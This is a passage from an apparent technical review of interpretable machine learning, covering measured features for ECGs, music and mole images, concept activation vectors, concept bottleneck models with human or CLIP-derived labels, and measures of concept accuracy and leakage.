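The confirmation step is weaker than it appears because it used only ten clips per neuron. An expression with a true trigger rate of 30% would trigger its neuron on at least five of ten clips about 15% of the time. One genre neuron, described as "crisp and smooth", passed with seven out of ten but showed no detectable difference in the statistical test (p = 0.56). The rule also doesn't account for how often clips that don't fit the description trigger the neuron. An instrument neuron described as "loud and smooth" passed with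 50%, although 30% of the clips that didn't fit also triggered it.

The vocabulary also limits the search, because the tags cover only eight of the 57 inputs and none refers to an MFCC. If a neuron mostly responds to MFCCs, the search can only describe it using tags that happen to correlate with them. This might be why most neurons went unconfirmed, though the small samples could also explain it.

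The expressions are post-hoc explanations, so editing one would not change the neuron it describes. They also don't show what a neuron contributes to the final answer.

### Measuring a mole

Images can be measured too, especially in medicine, where doctors often use checklists. Dermatologists assess moles with the ABCD rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a special magnifier). *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments* (McGill, Khreis and Radaideh, 2026) describes a program that computes all four from a photograph.

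The program first separates the dark lesion from the paler skin. For asymmetry, it folds the lesion along its long and short axes and gives a point for each axis where the halves differ by more than 15%. For the border, it follows eight lines outwards from the centre and counts how many cross an abrupt change in brightness. It groups the pixels by colour and counts the distinct groups, and it looks for four kinds of structure, such as dots and streaks. A formula from clinical practice combines the scores:

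total = 1.3 × A + 0.1 × B + 0.5 × C + 0.5 × D

A total below 4.75 means benign, above 5.45 means malignant, and anything in between is suspicious. A lesion that is asymmetric along both axes, with five abrupt borders, four colours and three structures, scores 2.6 + 0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 6.6, which is in the malignant range. If it were asymmetric along only one axis, the total would be 5.3, which is in the suspicious range. A dermatologist could change the weights, the cutoffs or the 15%.

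However, the scores did not predict cancer well. McGill and colleagues used 1,000 images, half of them malignant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best classifier they trained on the four scores and the total reached 59.5%. A small neural network trained on the pixels reached 78.5%. (A larger network, pretrained on everyday photographs, managed only 51.5%, so using the pixels is no guarantee of success.)

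McGill and colleagues attribute the loss to reducing a detailed image to five numbers. Poor measurement could be another cause. For example, their program counts a streak wherever it finds enough straight lines, and a few hairs might produce those. The same formula might do better if a dermatologist scored the four properties by eye.

### How exact the measurements are

The main advantage of measured features is that the same program always gives the same number for the same file, and anyone can trace where that number came from. But a different program, or a second scan of the same patient, may give a different number.

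Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*, ran three measuring programs on the recordings that Chen and colleagues later used. The two commercial programs, found in millions of ECG machines, agreed well on most standard durations and heights, with correlations above 0.9. They agreed less well on small secondary waves, which are hard to detect and may be defined differently in each program. The third program, which is free, differed from them most on the heights of the P, Q and S waves. A threshold that works with one program may therefore need adjusting for another. One commercial program also found first-degree heart block in 1,240 recordings, while cardiologists had noted it in 793. Cardiologists may leave out borderline cases, so the difference doesn't show which was right.

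The review *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer* cites a study in which only 31% of the features measured from medical scans stayed stable when patients had a repeat scan, compared with 84% of features learned by a network. A fixed formula can be very sensitive to image noise, while a network may learn less sensitive features.

Measurements can also fail outside the setting they were designed for. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) applied 88 standard speech measurements to recordings of people, dogs, bats, birds, mosquitoes and marine mammals. They warn that the pitch values may be unreliable because the measurements were designed for human voices.

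The names given to these features can also be misleading. Das and Hitzler call their tags "proxy labels". Their "soft" tag relies on RMS energy, which depends on the recording level, so a rock band recorded quietly is "soft" and a whisper close to the microphone may be "loud". "Bright" has better support, because research on timbre, the character of a sound, links the spectral centroid to perceived brightness. But Chasle Cauchy, Tailleur and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Timbre Traits for Interpretable Assessment of Musical Sound Synthesizers*, note that the relationship between measurements and words is often complex. People also don't fully agree on how to apply the words. When musicians rated instruments on 20 traits such as "woody" and "nasal", individual ratings correlated with the average at about 0.7. Medical images have a similar problem. Clinicians treat a mole diameter above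 6 millimetres as a warning sign, but the photographs used in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) had no scale, so the paper's "diameter" is a number of pixels that depends on the magnification.

Percentile tags depend on the dataset. About a quarter of the training clips will be tagged "bright" even if the whole collection sounds dull. The piano clip in the example was "soft" because its energy of 0.04 was low for that collection. In a collection of solo lute recordings with a 75th percentile of 0.03, the same clip would be "loud". Retraining the system on a new collection can therefore change what a rule about soft music means, even if nobody edits the rule. Storing the thresholds as numbers avoids this but makes the rules less readable.

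### What the measurements leave out

How much accuracy a classifier loses by using measured features instead of the raw signal depends heavily on the task. Strodthoff and colleagues trained classifiers on the measurements from each of their three programs and compared these classifiers with a published network that takes the raw ECG. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the labels in each group.

| What the model predicts | Measured features | Raw ECG |
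|---|---|---|
| All 71 labels | 0.856–0.875 | 0.925 |
| 5 broad diagnostic groups | 0.899–0.924 | 0.928 |
| 19 labels for the shape of the waves | 0.776–0.803 | 0.896 |
| 12 labels for heart rhythm | 0.870–0.964 | 0.957 |

The classifiers that used measurements fell furthest behind the raw-signal network on the shape of the waves, which a few durations and heights describe only crudely. On rhythm, which depends largely on the timing between beats, one set of measurements gave better results than the network. The classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A single tree small enough to edit would probably score lower.

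For some conditions, the traditional measurements may contain nearly all the useful information. *Using Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery in Physiological Signals* (2020) tested this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that doctors recognise by uneven gaps between beats and missing P waves. It trained networks on raw ECGs but prevented them from using the information in measurements of the gaps or the P waves. Performance dropped sharply, and the researchers concluded that an ordinary network might not learn much beyond those two sets of measurements. Predicting death is different because there is no standard list of signs to measure. In *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019), a network trained on the raw traces did better than a model given 9 standard measurements and 30 patterns from the clinical reports.

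Averaging over time can lose as much information as the choice of features. In *Music Genre Classification*, Parajuli, Karna and Dhakal (2026) compared nine classifiers on eight genres of Nepali music. With 51 measurements averaged over each 30-second clip, the best classifier got 71% right. A network given the full spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies change over time, also got 71%. Accuracy rose to 84% only when they added a component that follows the order of events. One of the biggest gains was for Lok Dohori, a style in which singers answer each other in turn. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from at most 0.68 with the averaged measurements to 0.91. An average over 30 seconds can't record who sang when. Measuring how often the voice changes might recover some of this information, and a person could still write a rule about it, but someone would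 first have to think of that measurement.

### When the raw-signal model stays in use

Suppose a hospital already uses a network that takes raw ECGs as input, and a team builds a CoExplain model for the same diagnoses from measured durations. The new model's tree may match that model almost perfectly, but it doesn't explain the old network, which may depend on a wave shape that nobody measured. The hospital could switch to the new model and accept any loss of accuracy. It could instead train a tree to predict the old network's outputs from the measurements, but that tree would be a post-hoc explanation, limited to what the measurements can express.

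Nolasco and colleagues tried to predict their 88 measurements from the internal activations of six audio models. They could predict loudness fairly well (R² = 0.76, where 1 is perfect) and pitch much less well (0.33). But they point out that a model may contain information about loudness without using it to identify a species. Editing a rule about loudness might then not correspond to any change in the raw-signal model.

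The same caution applies to Das and Hitzler's neurons. Their network's only input was the 57 numbers, so we should expect some of its neurons to fit descriptions made from those numbers. A network trained on the recordings could also learn the order of the notes or the way a string is plucked, which no combination of the 16 tags would describe.

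## Building a layer of named concepts for images

No known formula can detect "striped" or "hooked beak" from pixels the way a program can calculate a duration from a heartbeat trace. But people can point to examples of these concepts, and a network can learn from those examples. Methods of this kind start with a list of concept names and try to assign each one a reliable score.

### Concept vectors

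Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to test whether a trained network responds to a concept that a person has in mind. They called it TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst takes five steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. For some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
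2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the network's zebra score z rises as the activations a(x) move slightly along v. This slope is S(x) = ∇z(a(x)) · v.
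5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the slope is positive.

If the slope is positive for 90 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score doesn't measure how steep the slope is, so a concept with very little effect can still score 1 if its effect is always positive. Because even a random set of pictures yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

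A vector captures whatever its example pictures have in common, which may not be what the name means. When Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. TCAV also can't show whether the tested concepts account for the whole prediction, and Yeh and colleagues point out that the concept that matters most may not be among them. And because TCAV leaves the network unchanged, it gives people nothing to edit.

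### The bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron to match its concept. The resulting model has the two-layer form g(h(x)) introduced earlier, where h is the concept layer and g is the editing layer.

Each training image needs a label y and a value c₁ to cₖ for each of the k concepts. The loss for one image is:

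L = L_task(g(h(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(hⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises wrong concepts. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the bird has a yellow belly, giving that concept a probability of 0.9 leads to a penalty of 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 leads to a penalty of 2.30.

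Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts.

- *Joint* training minimises the whole loss at once, with λ setting the balance. The concept scores can adjust to help the final decision, but they may drift away from their names in the process.
- *Sequential* training fits h to the concept labels first, then fits g to the scores that h produces. The second stage can learn to rely less on a concept that h detects badly. The scores can no longer adjust to the task, which may cost accuracy.
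- *Independent* training fits g to the true concept values. When the model is in use, g gets h's imperfect scores instead, and it has had no practice with their errors.

A person who writes a rule about yellow bellies is in effect training g independently, because the rule refers to actual bellies rather than to a particular detector's outputs.

The models were tested on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The X-ray models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The bird models chose among 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

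| | Knees: typical error in grade (RMSE) | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee images, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, which probably helped. On the bird images, the bottleneck raised error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

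Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the bird concepts from the ordinary network with linear classifiers, much as TCAV does. The classifiers got 9.3% of the concept values wrong, about three times as many as the bottleneck models. When people know in advance which concepts they want, training the model on those concepts works better than searching for them afterwards.

### Correcting a score by hand

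If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the X-ray for a bone spur, they can set the bone-spur score to zero, and g then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues called this an intervention and simulated it by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

How much the corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best, because its second stage had learned from true concept values. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error, because its concept scores no longer corresponded to the labels. In the sequential and joint bird models, the second stage takes raw scores with no fixed scale, so there is no obvious number for "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of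 the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

These results from 2020 started much of the later research, but no human experts took part, and the simulated expert never made a mistake. The bird experiment was also easier than real use. Because the original attribute labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. A "corrected" wing colour was therefore the colour typical of the species, so it also gave the model information about which species the bird was.

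On knee X-rays, corrections helped less when g was a single linear layer than when it was a small neural network, although both were about equally accurate beforehand. This result is awkward for editable explanations because the linear layer is the version that people can read and edit. Koh and colleagues could not explain it.

### Labels from people and from other datasets

Labelling concepts by hand is slow. Asking 112 questions about each of 11,788 photographs requires about 1.3 million answers, which would take about 2,400 hours at 6.6 seconds each, the rate that Chen and colleagues assumed for labelling heart patients. The majority vote also erases differences within a species. If most photographs of a species show yellow-bellied males, the vote labels the pale females "yellow belly" as well. The concept layer then learns to predict yellow bellies that aren't there, an error that an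 ornithologist could not fix by editing the rules.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, borrowed labels from other datasets. They started with a trained network and fitted a concept vector vᵢ for each concept, as in TCAV, using 50 pairs of pictures. The concept's score measures how far an image's activations extend along that vector:

scoreᵢ(x) = a(x) · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²

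A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, then makes the decision from these scores. Fitting this layer does not change the original network or the vectors.

The new model for separating malignant from benign skin lesions used eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from another dermatology collection. It reached an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network. On a second set of skin images the gap was larger, at 0.736 against 0.821, although the paper describes both results as a match. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 general concepts such as "snow" and "stripes".

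Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of that loss by adding a second linear layer that uses the original activations, which raised accuracy to 68.0%. But because this layer bypasses the concepts, deleting "snow" from the rules doesn't guarantee that the decision no longer depends on snow.

### Concepts from a language model, scores from CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can score a picture for a concept without labelled examples of that concept. One of its two networks turns pictures into vectors, and the other turns phrases into vectors. Training on captioned pictures from the web moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The score for "yellow belly" is the similarity between the phrase's vector and the picture's. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP's phrase vectors as their concept vectors and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 60.0%. They warn that CLIP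 is less reliable for specialist terms like "blue-whitish veil".

That version works only if the converted network is CLIP's own image network. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues removed this restriction in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) and also automated writing the list of concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of a class name, near-duplicates of other concepts, and concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images.

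Next, they added a linear layer to the network and trained it so that each concept's score rose and fell across the images roughly as CLIP's score did. They dropped the concepts whose scores did not follow CLIP's. The final layer was sparse, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. A complete run took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. The largest model, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, had 4,505 concepts.

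The method saves a lot of labour but creates two difficulties for an editor. First, asking for "things commonly seen around" a class can produce concepts that are not properties of the object, like the garden feeders in the earlier goldfinch example. Oikarinen and colleagues did not ask this question for birds. Second, the scores have no natural threshold. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the final layer takes standardised scores, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average training image. The meaning of a rule then depends on the collection, as with the percentile tags for music.

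*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 and CLIP more directly. Its system, LaBo, collects 500 GPT-3 sentences about each class, splits them into short phrases and removes the class names. It then selects phrases that each match few classes and together cover a variety of properties. CLIP's similarity scores between an image and these phrases go straight into a linear layer, with no concept training in between.

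LaBo is more accurate than a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors when training data are scarce. With one training picture per class, it averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for the linear classifier. GPT-3 had already supplied LaBo with facts about the classes that the linear classifier had to infer from a single picture. With all the training data, LaBo was slightly less accurate, at 85.7% against 87.4%. It uses as many as 10,000 concepts for ImageNet, which makes its decisions hard to explain, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out.

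Other researchers reverse the order and name features that a network has already learned, as in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), so they cannot choose the concepts in advance.

### Scores for each part of a picture

One score for a whole photograph doesn't show where the concept is. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, built SALF-CBM, which maps where each concept appears. They made 49 copies of each training picture, drew a red circle at a different point of a 7 × 7 grid on each copy, and scored the copies with CLIP. The circle makes CLIP give more weight to the area inside it. They then trained a layer to predict these local scores from the original network's activations, so the finished model doesn't need the circles. A sparse layer classifies the picture using each concept's pooled map. Preparing the training data takes a lot of computation, since a million pictures require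 49 million CLIP evaluations.

The maps let users correct the model's concept scores in one area of an image. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter because it had detected signs in the area of the lights. Benou and Riklin Raviv raised the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that area, and the model gave the right answer. But a still photograph can't show flashing or a change of colour. The scores for these two concepts presumably reflect how traffic lights look, so raising them comes close to telling the model the answer.

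### Accuracy against the unrestricted network

The table compares accuracy on four collections. Places365 contains photographs of scenes such as kitchens and forests.

| | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts | 60.0% | – | – | – |
| Label-Free CBM | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| SALF-CBM, sparse | – | 74.4% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
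| SALF-CBM, all weights | – | 76.2% | 49.4% | 76.3% |

Early bottleneck models were less accurate than unrestricted classifiers, which discouraged people from using them, but the gap has nearly closed on these collections. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) try to close the rest of it by training the bottleneck both to predict the labels and to imitate an unrestricted classifier.

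Comparisons between papers need care. Oikarinen and colleagues report 59.6% for the post-hoc CBM on birds, far below the 74.3% they report for their own method. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues had measured the original bird network at only 61.2%, not 76.7%, so most of the apparent difference may come from different set-ups.

The more accurate versions are also harder to edit. The sparse ImageNet models have about 30 weights for each of 1,000 classes, or some 30,000 in total. A person could check the weights for one class, but hardly all of them. Meaningless concepts can also give high accuracy, as with the random mixtures of activations described earlier. Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings of letters as the concepts.

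### How good the automatic labels are

Debole, Passerini and colleagues compared automatic concept labels with human ones in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025; journal version 2026). They used the same expert list of concepts for every method, so the comparison covers the labels but not the choice of concepts.

Quality varied widely. On birds, Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes, reached 97% precision (the share of its detections that were right) and 90% recall (the share of true cases it found). On celebrity faces, these fell to 56% and 54%. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, its precision was 18% and CLIP's was 32%. Colours and shapes are not difficult in themselves, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such synthetic pictures in training.

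A second study, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), measured what a small number of expert labels adds. Its system, VH-CBM, estimates the concepts in a new picture from similar pictures that an expert has labelled. It measures similarity in the vector space of CLIP or of DINO, another pretrained vision model. The system uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, so it can request expert labels for the concepts with the most uncertain estimates. The table shows the F1 score of the final predictions, then the AUROC of the concept scores. VLG-CBM is a bottleneck model trained on labels from Grounding DINO.

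| | Faces | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, all expert labels | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.91 |
| LaBo | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Label-Free CBM | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.91 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.80 |
| VH-CBM with DINO, 340 labelled images | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.69 / 0.92 |

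On faces, the Label-Free CBM predicted gender almost perfectly, although its concept scores were poor. On birds, its final predictions were nearly as good as the fully labelled model's, but its concept scores were no better than guessing. A team that checked only the final predictions would miss the poor concept scores. One reason for the mismatch is leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found it hard to link even human-labelled concepts to anything meaningful in the image.

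VH-CBM came close to the fully labelled model on birds and matched it on skin lesions using the 340 labelled images, which were 7% of the bird training images and 4.8% of the skin images. Unlike LaBo's scores, VH-CBM's also behaved like probabilities, so a threshold of 0.5 has a clear meaning. The skin result has limited relevance to rule editing because the seven "concepts" were diagnoses, used to classify lesions as benign or malignant, whereas a dermatologist would want to write rules about visual features such as streaks and veils.

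All of these labelling models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Debole and colleagues expect larger ones to label better but use more computing power, so the low scores on faces and shapes may reflect the limits of CLIP and its contemporaries more than those of automatic labelling in general.

### How detection errors add up

Even when individual concept scores are mostly accurate, errors add up in a rule that combines several of them. Suppose a rule requires a yellow belly, a black crown and a short beak, and the concept layer gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The table shows the same calculation for longer rules.

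| Each concept correct | 3 concepts | 5 concepts | 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent, because a blurred photograph can make several scores wrong at once. All three inputs would be right for 90% of photographs if their errors always fell on the same ones, and for 70% if no two errors fell on the same photograph.

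A rule can give the right answer even when some of its inputs are wrong. If detection is equally good for present and absent concepts, the rule misses 27% of the birds that have all three properties. But it accepts only 0.1% of the birds that have none, because all three detections would have to fail. A rule that joins the concepts with "or" has the opposite problem and accepts 27% of the birds that have none. Requiring any two of the three would recognise 97% of the birds that have all three, but would also accept most birds that have exactly two. A list of weights can also rely on several concepts in this way. This may be how Koh and colleagues' models named the right species about three-quarters of the time even though the average photograph had almost four wrong concept values (3.4% of 112).

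An expert who sees the "and" rule miss 27% of goldfinches might loosen it, even though the rule is correct and the errors come from the concept detectors. Experts therefore need to see how accurate each concept's detector is before they change a rule.

### Choosing where the labels come from

The choice of method depends first on whether ordinary captions mention the concept. CLIP is reasonably likely to recognise "red" or "thorns" but unlikely to recognise the signs that dermatologists look for. For specialist concepts, an existing labelled collection is an easy place to start, provided its images resemble those the model will be used on.

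How accurate the labels must be also depends on how people will use the scores. Automatic labels may be enough to give a rough idea of what a classifier uses. If people will write thresholds and rules based on the scores, each error in a score becomes an error in their rule, so expert labels are worth paying for. A readable rule set might use only ten concepts, and labelling them in 340 images takes 3,400 answers, or about six hours at 6.6 seconds each.

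Whatever the source, a team needs to check the concept scores against expert-labelled images from its own task that it kept out of training. If the scores for "yellow belly" are too inaccurate on those images, the team can collect more labels for that concept or leave it out of the rules.

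## Checking that each concept means what its name says

Expert labels are expensive, so teams often judge a concept layer by the accuracy of the model's final predictions instead. But that accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts, as the random mixtures of activations described earlier show.

### Why random concepts work

Suppose a network's last layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the network answers "cat" when a₁ + a₂ is high. We define two concepts with randomly chosen weights, "striped" = a₁ + 2a₂ and "furry" = 3a₁ − a₂. Neither has anything to do with stripes or fur. But a new output layer that computes (4 × striped + furry) / 7 recovers exactly a₁ + a₂, so it is as accurate as the original network. Anyone reading its weights would conclude that stripes count four times as much as fur.

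Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a network has d activations and someone builds k random concepts from them. A linear classifier on the concepts can then copy any linear classifier on the activations, with an expected squared error E(k) that obeys:

E(k) ≤ λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and E(k) = 0 otherwise

Here w is the original classifier's list of weights and λ measures how widely the activations vary. With 512 activations, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that fewer concepts may be enough, because real networks' activations tend to vary in far fewer directions than there are activations. In their experiments, layers built from real concept lists were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

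### Allowing only a few concepts

Random concepts work because there are many of them, so one check is to limit how many the final layer can use. Srivastava, Yan and Weng count the concepts that have a nonzero weight for each class and call the average the Number of Effective Concepts. When this number is small, the accuracy of random concepts drops quickly. With a limit of five, their model beat earlier methods by 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points.

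Limiting the number of concepts reduces accuracy less when the concepts are carefully chosen. The method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reached reasonable accuracy with 50 concepts and gained little beyond 300. The system in *AnyBottle* (2026) matched an unrestricted classifier on six datasets, usually with far fewer concepts than other automatic methods.

However, passing this check doesn't show that the names are right. VLG-CBM labels its training pictures using the detector Grounding DINO, which searches each picture only for the concepts listed for that picture's class. If "yellow belly" is on the goldfinch's list but not the sparrow's, no sparrow can get that label, even if its belly is yellow. The labels therefore partly record the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that class information leaks into the concepts this way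 even when the model limits how many concepts it uses.

### Borrowed pictures and borrowed labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues identified two reasons why concepts go wrong when added to an already trained network. If the concept examples come from another dataset, "striped" may look different there than in the task's own images. A vision-language model such as CLIP, when used to label the task's images, may repeatedly make the same mistake, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water.

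They tested both on computer-generated pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, where the true concepts are known. Each model had a final classifier that learned to use the concept scores to sort the pictures into 36 classes. The researchers then replaced this classifier with the correct rule for assigning classes from the true concepts, the rule a well-informed expert would write in an editing layer.

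| Source of the concept examples or labels | Concepts right | Classes right, learned classifier | Classes right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
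| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row because it could adapt to whatever the scores meant. The correct rule is fixed, and with Grounding DINO's labels it barely beat guessing (about 3%). Concept accuracy was still 85%. The detector seldom recognised the shapes and textures, and since each picture has only a few of the possible concepts, a model that nearly always predicts "absent" is right most of the time. Concept accuracy can therefore also mislead unless it is measured separately for present and absent concepts.

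Random labelling errors did little harm because, unlike consistent errors, they mostly cancel out during training. The concept layer still learns correctly if the labelling error, multiplied by each activation, averages to zero over the images.

The study proposes a measure for each problem. For borrowed pictures, a team trains a classifier on the network's activations to tell the two collections apart. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the distance between the collections is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never makes a mistake. This distance had a correlation above 0.9 with how much worse the concepts did on the new images, and above 0.85 in a test with real bird photographs. Calculating it requires no concept labels for the task's images, so a team can do it before paying an expert.

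For borrowed labels, the study measures the size of the errors and their correlation with the activations. These measures are less useful because finding the errors requires the true labels. The correlation can also rank the label sources badly. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it ranked best by this criterion, although its concepts did worst under the correct rule.

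### What the bird scores respond to

Another way to check a name is to find which part of the picture affects the concept's score. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, did this for CUB, the bird photographs Koh and colleagues used. They first trained classifiers directly on the concepts people had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas published bottleneck models exceed 70%. The marks are noisy, with one annotator per photograph, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the bottleneck models get the rest of their accuracy.

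Much of the species information in the concept scores comes from outside the relevant body part. When each score was restricted to a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy fell only from 96% to 90%.

Even the restricted scores often responded to the wrong patch. Because the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same labels, any part that identifies the species predicts all its concepts well. With these labels, the scores peaked close to the right spot 80% of the time for head concepts and 18% of the time for body concepts. Many of the body, wing and tail scores responded to the head instead. Training on the labels for individual photographs gave more balanced results, with 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, though tails and legs remained below 10%.

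### Leakage

Small differences between concept scores can contain leakage, which is information beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose a model scores "yellow belly" at 0.95 for goldfinches and 0.85 for yellow warblers. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but a final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. A rule with a threshold of 0.5 can't, but retraining that threshold on data, as CoExplain's Enhance function does, might move it to 0.9 because that value separates the two species.

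*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated this leakage on artificial data whose concepts were deliberately useless for the task. A bottleneck with continuous scores still classified the data accurately, but accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the scores could only be yes or no. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a similar test on photographs, shuffling the concept labels among the training images so that they no longer match. A model that stays accurate after retraining on the shuffled labels must be getting its information some other way. Label-free models, which have continuous scores, leaked strongly.

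Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced the two measures that later work has adopted. Both use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about b from learning a. Entropy, H(b), is the uncertainty about b to begin with. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the model's score and y for the class label. *Concept-task leakage* is:

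CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

With two equally common species, the species label has an entropy of 1 bit. If the true belly colour provides 0.4 bits about the species and the model's "yellow belly" score provides 0.7, the leakage is (0.7 − 0.4) / 1 = 0.3. The score removes 70% of the uncertainty about the species, which is 30 percentage points more than the true belly colour could remove.

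*Inter-concept leakage* is the corresponding excess between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

If every entropy is 1 bit, the scores for "yellow belly" and "black crown" share 0.25 bits, and the true properties share 0.1 bits, this leakage is 0.15. A model's overall figures are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) developed a similar approach at about the same time and tested it on synthetic data with known amounts of leakage.

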